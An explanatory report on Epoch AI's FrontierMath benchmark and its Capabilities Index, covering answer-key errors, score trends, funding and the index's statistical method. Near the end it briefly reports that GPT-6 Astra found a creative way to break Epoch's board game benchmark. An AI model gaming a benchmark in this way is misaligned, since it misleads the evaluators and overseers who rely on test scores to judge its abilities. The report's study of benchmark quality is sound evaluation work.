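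The errors also affected Epoch's forecasts. Epoch had earlier run many models repeatedly and estimated that less than 70% of FrontierMath was within reach of the models of the time. Some of the remaining problems were out of reach because the answer key was wrong, so better models would not have solved them.

### From 6% to 98% in 14 months

When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reported that OpenAI's o4-mini led with 6.3%, solving three of the 48 private problems. Most leading models scored zero.

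| Date | Model | Tier 4 score | Version of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini | 6% | Original |
| Autumn 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | Original |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | Original |
| First half of 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88% | Corrected |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 98% | Corrected |

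The jump from 38% to 88% comes partly from corrections to the benchmark. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 of the 48 private problems, but only about 30 of the 48 were free of errors. If all 18 were among those 30, it solved about 60% of the error-free problems, and the corrections account for a little under half of the jump.

OpenAI wrote in *GPT-6 Astra* that its new model "saturates" Tier 4 with a score of 98%. If that score covers the 41 corrected problems that Epoch keeps private, Astra missed only one, since 40 out of 41 is 97.6%. Scores that high leave almost no room to tell better models apart.

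Scores on the held-out problems give no clear sign that OpenAI trained on the others. On Tier 4, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not. On Tiers 1 to 3, where Epoch had chosen at random which solutions to withhold, the model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. But with only 53 withheld solutions in Tiers 1 to 3, a gap would need to be roughly 15 points to be significant, so the test could miss a modest advantage. A more convincing test would compare the gap with that of another company's model that had seen none of the answers.

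A model can also score well without doing the mathematics a problem's author had in mind. GPT-5.4 Pro appears to have solved one Tier 4 problem by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the work. Jay Pantone, who wrote two of the problems, accepted the models' solutions as valid but noted in Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* that the models had used numerical shortcuts he did not intend. Finding an overlooked paper is a useful research skill, but a model that relies on it may struggle where no such paper exists.

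### Problems nobody has solved

In July 2026 Epoch launched FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection of problems that mathematicians have seriously tried and failed to solve. Because nobody knows the solutions, companies can't train on them, and there is no answer key that could be wrong. Instead, each problem comes with a verifier, a program that checks whether a proposed solution works. For example, a computer can test a proposed integer solution to a polynomial equation in moments, even if nobody knows one that works.

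Mathematicians proposed the problems, and an editorial board of Thomas Bloom, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik judged how notable they were. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes four grades. The lowest requires a problem at least ten years old that two independent teams have worked on, and the highest is for a result that would be among the year's best in all of mathematics.

Checking solutions by computer limits which problems can be included. A verifier can check that an object has the right properties but cannot confirm that no such object exists, so the collection favours problems that ask for a construction, especially in combinatorics and number theory. Epoch guesses that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution that a verifier could accept. It does not report a percentage for each model, and it retires a problem once an AI has solved it.

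Epoch followed this on 1 September 2026 with a benchmark that does give percentages. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom chose them for their importance and difficulty from the 652 still open on his website. A model must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, with $300 of computation and 72 hours per attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models tested solved none.

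In further attempts with larger budgets and different setups, Astra solved five of the 68 at least once. These attempts cost over $220,000, about 11 times as much as the benchmark run. Epoch excluded them from Astra's official score, which prevents the confusion over o3, whose headline figure came from unusually generous settings. The low score may also understate what Astra can do, because writing a proof in Lean can be harder than finding it. One 18-page proof by an OpenAI model took 1.2 million lines of Lean, because Lean's library lacked a result the proof relied on.

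Adamczewski and Bloom argue in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the announced AI breakthroughs in mathematics do not amount to a systematic study. AI companies publicize their successes without saying how many problems they tried, and a fixed list of problems makes that number known. A forecasting institute is well placed to make this kind of measurement, while a company trying to sell its model has less reason to do so.

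### Was OpenAI's money necessary?

Epoch defends the original deal by saying that a benchmark of this quality needed substantial resources and that it approached several potential funders before reaching an agreement with OpenAI. Nat Friedman, an investor in AI companies, had paid only for a pilot. One LessWrong commenter used Epoch's job advertisements to estimate that the full benchmark cost between $400,000 and $2 million, but assumed about 1,000 problems, more than three times as many as OpenAI commissioned. Epoch spent about $2.9 million in 2024. Even the low end of that estimate would have been a sizeable part of its budget, so the claim that FrontierMath would not have existed without OpenAI's money is believable, at least for 2024.

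Some critics objected only that Epoch had concealed OpenAI's funding and access. Others thought the access itself was harmful because it gave one company a scarce, well-made test to guide its research. Disclosure addresses only the first objection, and OpenAI's competitors still cannot see the problems.

On the evidence so far, OpenAI's funding did not bias the published results. Epoch reported a lower o3 score than OpenAI had advertised, and later ranked an Anthropic model first. But the arrangement did compromise Epoch's independence, because OpenAI controlled when Epoch could name its sponsor and still controls who else may see most of the problems.

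Epoch chose different terms for Open Problems. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organization, funded a pilot, and Epoch alone owns the benchmark. Epoch sells any buyer access to the verifiers, which helps cover the mathematicians' pay. When the benchmark launched, OpenAI was the only company that had bought access.

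## The Epoch Capabilities Index

FrontierMath's hardest tier went from almost unsolved to almost completely solved in 14 months. Epoch AI finds that models tend to saturate a benchmark within one to three years, after which every leading model scores near the top. A benchmark can also be too hard to tell weak models apart. OpenAI's first GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much better. Each benchmark can therefore measure only a short stretch of AI progress, and old and new models have seldom been tested on the same ones.

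Epoch launched the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in 2025. It joins these stretches into a single scale and gives each model one score. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which three Epoch researchers wrote with Samuel Albanie and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind funded the paper. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, Epoch has full rights over the index, and the index's code is public.

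### Comparing models that took different tests

The method adapts item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who sat different exams. It predicts a model's score on a benchmark from three numbers:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. When *C* equals *D*, the model should score 50%.

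Suppose two models have taken three tests between them, all with a slope of 0.1 (the figures are invented).

| | Old test | Middle test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 82% | 27% | Not taken |
| Model B | Not taken | 62% | 18% |

Model A has the higher average, 54.5% against 40%, but only because it skipped the hard test. Rearranging the formula gives a fairer comparison:

*C* − *D* = ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) ÷ α

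If the middle test has a difficulty of 145, A's score of 27% puts A about 10 points below that, at 135, and B's 62% puts B 5 points above it, at 150. A's 82% on the old test then implies that the old test has a difficulty of 120, and B's 18% on the hard test implies a difficulty of 165. The formula gives the missing scores, which are about 5% for A on the hard test and about 95% for B on the old one.

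Real results give conflicting answers because models do better on some tests than their overall ability would suggest. The 2025 paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible combinations. Software then searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimized the total error.

A benchmark's slope determines how precisely it can distinguish models, and over what range. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, with the puzzles of ARC-AGI. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but going from 20% to 80% takes a model about 35 more index points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at distinguishing models near its difficulty and worse at distinguishing models far from it. *A benchmark is a sensor*, which uses the index as a simplified example, describes the trade-off this creates for benchmark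 designers. Questions of similar difficulty measure a narrow range precisely, while questions of mixed difficulty cover a wide range with more noise.

### What one point means

Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does stretching the whole scale and shrinking the slopes to match. Epoch therefore has to choose two fixed points, and it sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Scores are meaningful only relative to one another, and one point is a twentieth of the distance between those two models. When a benchmark's difficulty matches a model's capability, one more point of capability raises the expected score by about 2 percentage points at WeirdML's slope and about 5 at ARC-AGI's.

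The index can be related to practical work through METR's time horizon, which estimates the length of software task, measured by how long people take, that a model fails half the time. At launch, Epoch AI found that five points on the index roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon. The 2025 paper tested this relationship by fitting a formula to about 60% of METR's models and checking it on the rest. Index scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Individually, the 18 benchmarks with enough data typically explained 62%. FrontierMath explained 97%, but on only about ten models.

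The paper extended the trend to October 2028 and projected a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30. If the paper's formula gives minutes, as its result of about three hours for GPT-5 suggests, the projected score corresponds to roughly 1,900 hours, which is 11 weeks of round-the-clock work or almost a year of 40-hour weeks, not 17 weeks.

### Faster growth since 2024

The best models' scores have risen faster since 2024, but the size of the change depends on where one puts the break.

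| Analysis | Slower growth (points a year) | Faster growth (points a year) | Where the break falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, converted to the index's scale | about 8 | about 16 | April 2024 |
| Epoch's later update, as reported by Tech Jack Solutions | 8.2 | 15.5 | Early 2024 |
| Epoch's analysis of September 2026 data | 6 | 14 | September 2024, with the first reasoning models |

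The middle row comes from Tech Jack Solutions, a secondary source, but it agrees well with the paper. For the last row, Epoch AI fitted one line to reasoning models and another to earlier models. When OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024, the reasoning line was nearly five points above the line for earlier models. This jump may explain why the first two analyses put the break earlier, because a single line that bends but cannot jump has to start climbing sooner to reach the same height.

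Two things weaken the evidence for a doubling in speed. The paper's test for sudden accelerations also detected them in 38% of simulated histories that contained none, so Ho and his co-authors recommend using it only to flag cases for further study. The slow early period is also hard to measure, because the record rose by only about four points in the 15 months after GPT-4's release, while Epoch's 90% interval for GPT-4 ran from 121 to 130. METR's data provide some support, with a similar acceleration in 2024, but both measures rely on tests that people design around what current models can and can't do.

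The table compares later records with Epoch's line for reasoning models, which it fitted to records up to Claude Fable 5.

| Model | Release | Score | Trend line at release | 90% range for a new record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 150 | 147–154 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153 | 154 | 151–158 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 | 162 | 159–167 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 169 | 165 | 162–171 |
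| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | 168 | 164–174 |

Fable 5.2 is six points above the line, or about five months ahead of schedule, and at the top of the range. Stewart and his colleagues said that AI might be speeding up its own development but called the score "just one data point". A month earlier, Stewart had reported that leading models could not yet automate AI research, according to InnovationEval, Epoch's new test of that ability.

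Scores for the newest record holders are also less certain than those of models close to GPT-5, one of the scale's two fixed points. Epoch's interval for Claude Fable 5 was more than six points wide, against about two for GPT-5.1. Epoch re-estimates every score whenever new results come in, so today's records may change. The 2025 paper warned that difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks were probably too high, since hardly any model had done well on them. A model that does well on such a benchmark could therefore be scored too high until more results arrive.

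### The Bayesian version

In November 2026 Epoch changed how it estimates the scores. The old method found the single best-fitting set of values, then repeated the calculation on 500 random resamples of the data to see how much the results varied. Barry (2026) introduced the replacement, which he developed with his colleague Emilia Álvarez, in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*.

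The new method starts by treating a very wide range of capabilities and difficulties as equally likely, then uses the benchmark results to estimate which combinations are plausible. Software draws thousands of these combinations, each with a capability for every model and a difficulty and slope for every benchmark. A model's score is its average capability across the draws, and its 90% interval excludes the highest and lowest 5% of those values.

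Epoch can estimate the probability that one model is more capable than another by calculating the share of draws in which the first is ahead. Its standard procedure produces 4,000 draws. Epoch now gives GPT-6 Astra a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

Comparing the two models' intervals would not give the same answer. If a benchmark used to test both is harder than estimated, both models' capability estimates should rise, so one model can be almost certainly ahead even when their intervals overlap.

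The new method also estimates how noisy each benchmark is, with noise greatest around a score of 50% and shrinking towards 0% and 100%. If a benchmark's scores are typically off by 10 percentage points at 50%, they should be off by about 6 at 90%. Epoch now includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, where results are most informative.

Scores for models stronger than GPT-4 moved by only about one point on average, so the old scores were not badly wrong. Epoch fixes the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, so those scores have no uncertainty, and every other model's interval shows its position relative to those two. The 72% figure assumes that a single number can describe a model's abilities, and it does not mean that Astra would beat Opus 5.5 on 72% of tasks.

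### Choosing the tests and collecting the scores

The choice of benchmarks affects the ranking. Epoch now uses 41 and looks for benchmarks that are varied, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated. It also keeps older saturated ones, such as the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, so that the scale covers early models. It leaves out rankings based on head-to-head votes because the formula requires scores between 0% and 100%.

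The 2025 paper says that its selection of benchmarks probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. It also describes a flaw in the method. Because the index uses a benchmark's overall score instead of the results on each question, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence. Using question-level results would fix this, but developers often do not publish them. In replies to Epoch AI's LessWrong launch post, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch's staff said they planned to let users choose their own set of benchmarks, which would show readers how much a ranking depends on that choice.

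Many of the scores come from the companies being ranked, which have reason to publish only their best results. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that this could bias the index and says Epoch balances it with its own tests and with independent leaderboards, whose owners publish good and bad results alike. For the 2025 paper, Epoch ran only five of the benchmarks itself and took scores for more than 30 from outside sources.

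Aigazine reported that Epoch has also changed the index to use each model's strongest result on a benchmark instead of rating every setting separately. GPT-5 mini's scores support this, since it had 142 at its medium reasoning setting and its single score in the September 2026 data is 146. One score per model is easier to read, but the new rule favours models that people have tested in many configurations.

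Developers can also train for particular benchmarks, or on text that contains the questions. Epoch reports some evidence that makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do more of this, so the index may understate how far those models trail the best closed ones. For example, Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, scored 157, a level that OpenAI's models had reached in February or March. If training for the tests had added three points (a hypothetical figure), the true lag would be seven or eight months instead of about five.

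### One number for uneven abilities

Because the index is a single number, it does not show what each model is good at. In the 2025 paper, Anthropic's Claude models did better than their index scores predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which asks where a photograph was taken. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. An earlier Epoch analysis, which the paper cites, found that two numbers explained most of the variation between models. The first was close to the index, and the second, which Epoch called "Claudiness", measured strength in coding combined with weakness in mathematics and vision.

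Even so, the single number predicts benchmark scores well, explaining an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Epoch has since added separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity on the same scale. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well in mathematics as a typical model with a general score of 160. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a May 2026 analysis by Barry titled "Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math", so the pattern from 2025 had lasted.

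Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes a deeper objection to all measures of AI capability. He argues that to say progress has doubled in speed, one needs a scale on which each step is the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius is the same amount of warming. No measure of AI has that property, because each one tracks something related to capability but not identical to it.

Epoch says that, in theory, going from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. This follows from the curve Epoch chose to link capability to scores. A differently shaped curve could keep the models in the same order but stretch one part of the scale, making growth after 2024 look faster or slower. The index is therefore more reliable for showing which model is ahead than for showing whether progress has become 1.95 times as fast, the paper's figure. Comparisons with METR's time horizon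 help, since hours have a meaning outside the model, but the relationship between the index and the time horizon could also change.

### Benchmark Reviews

Errors in the benchmarks carry over into the index. If a third of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong, even a perfect model scores only about 67%. With a slope of 0.1, the formula would place that model just seven points above the benchmark's difficulty, however capable it was. Adding more models would not help, because they would all have the same maximum score.

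In FrontierMath, an error rate this high went unnoticed for more than a year. Epoch's researchers had also found errors in other benchmarks, including two used in the index, SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld, a test of computer use. In October 2026 Epoch made this work systematic by launching Benchmark Reviews, which Stewart describes as an auditing initiative meant to be a consistent source of information on benchmark quality. The reviews classify benchmarks as verified, flawed or lacking enough information to judge.

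The same newsletter reported that GPT-6 Astra had found a creative way to break Epoch's own board game benchmark. Reviewers therefore have to check for tricks that a capable model might use as well as for wrong answers, and a sound benchmark may no longer pass review a year later.

Epoch is well qualified to review benchmarks after its mistakes with FrontierMath, but it also builds benchmarks that compete for attention with the ones it reviews. The labels would be more convincing if outsiders reviewed Epoch's own benchmarks.

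### Who uses the index

Google DeepMind is the clearest example of an AI developer taking part in the index. Shah and Albanie work on its AGI Safety and Alignment team, which studies models and their dangers, so the index connects Epoch more closely to safety researchers than to the people who train Gemini. Shah's earlier remark that his company applies a method it developed with Epoch to its internal models very probably refers to the method behind the index.

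The index does not obviously favour the company that paid for the research. Of the 13 reasoning models that had set a record by June 2026, ten came from OpenAI, two from Google and one from Anthropic.

Anthropic seems to have adopted the method, though it was not a partner in the research. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary on a personal website, describes a version that Anthropic introduced in its safety evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview and that combines internal and public benchmarks. If the summary is right, this is stronger evidence than a testimonial, because a developer would be using a forecasting institute's tool to help judge whether its own model is dangerous.

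Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts when AI will automate its own development, gave feedback on the 2025 paper. Epoch AI also thanks Lifland for his help with the index. The paper's test for accelerations considers a scenario in which automated research suddenly speeds up progress. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project and advises Epoch, wrote that scenario with co-authors. These connections don't show how much the group's forecasts rely on the index. Ryan Greenblatt, who had reviewed GATE, and Parker Whitfill, who had questioned Epoch's estimates of algorithmic progress, were among the paper's other readers.

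Forecasters also bet on the index on Manifold, a site that uses play money. The market *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* matches a question in a forecasting survey by AI Digest. At one point its traders considered a score from 170 to 175 most likely, at 29%. The market settles on the highest score Epoch reports at the end of the year, even if Epoch revises its method, but the person who settles it can adjust the scores or declare the result ambiguous if the scores' meaning has changed. Fable 5.2 is at 174, so a one-point change, the average in November's revision, could affect who wins.
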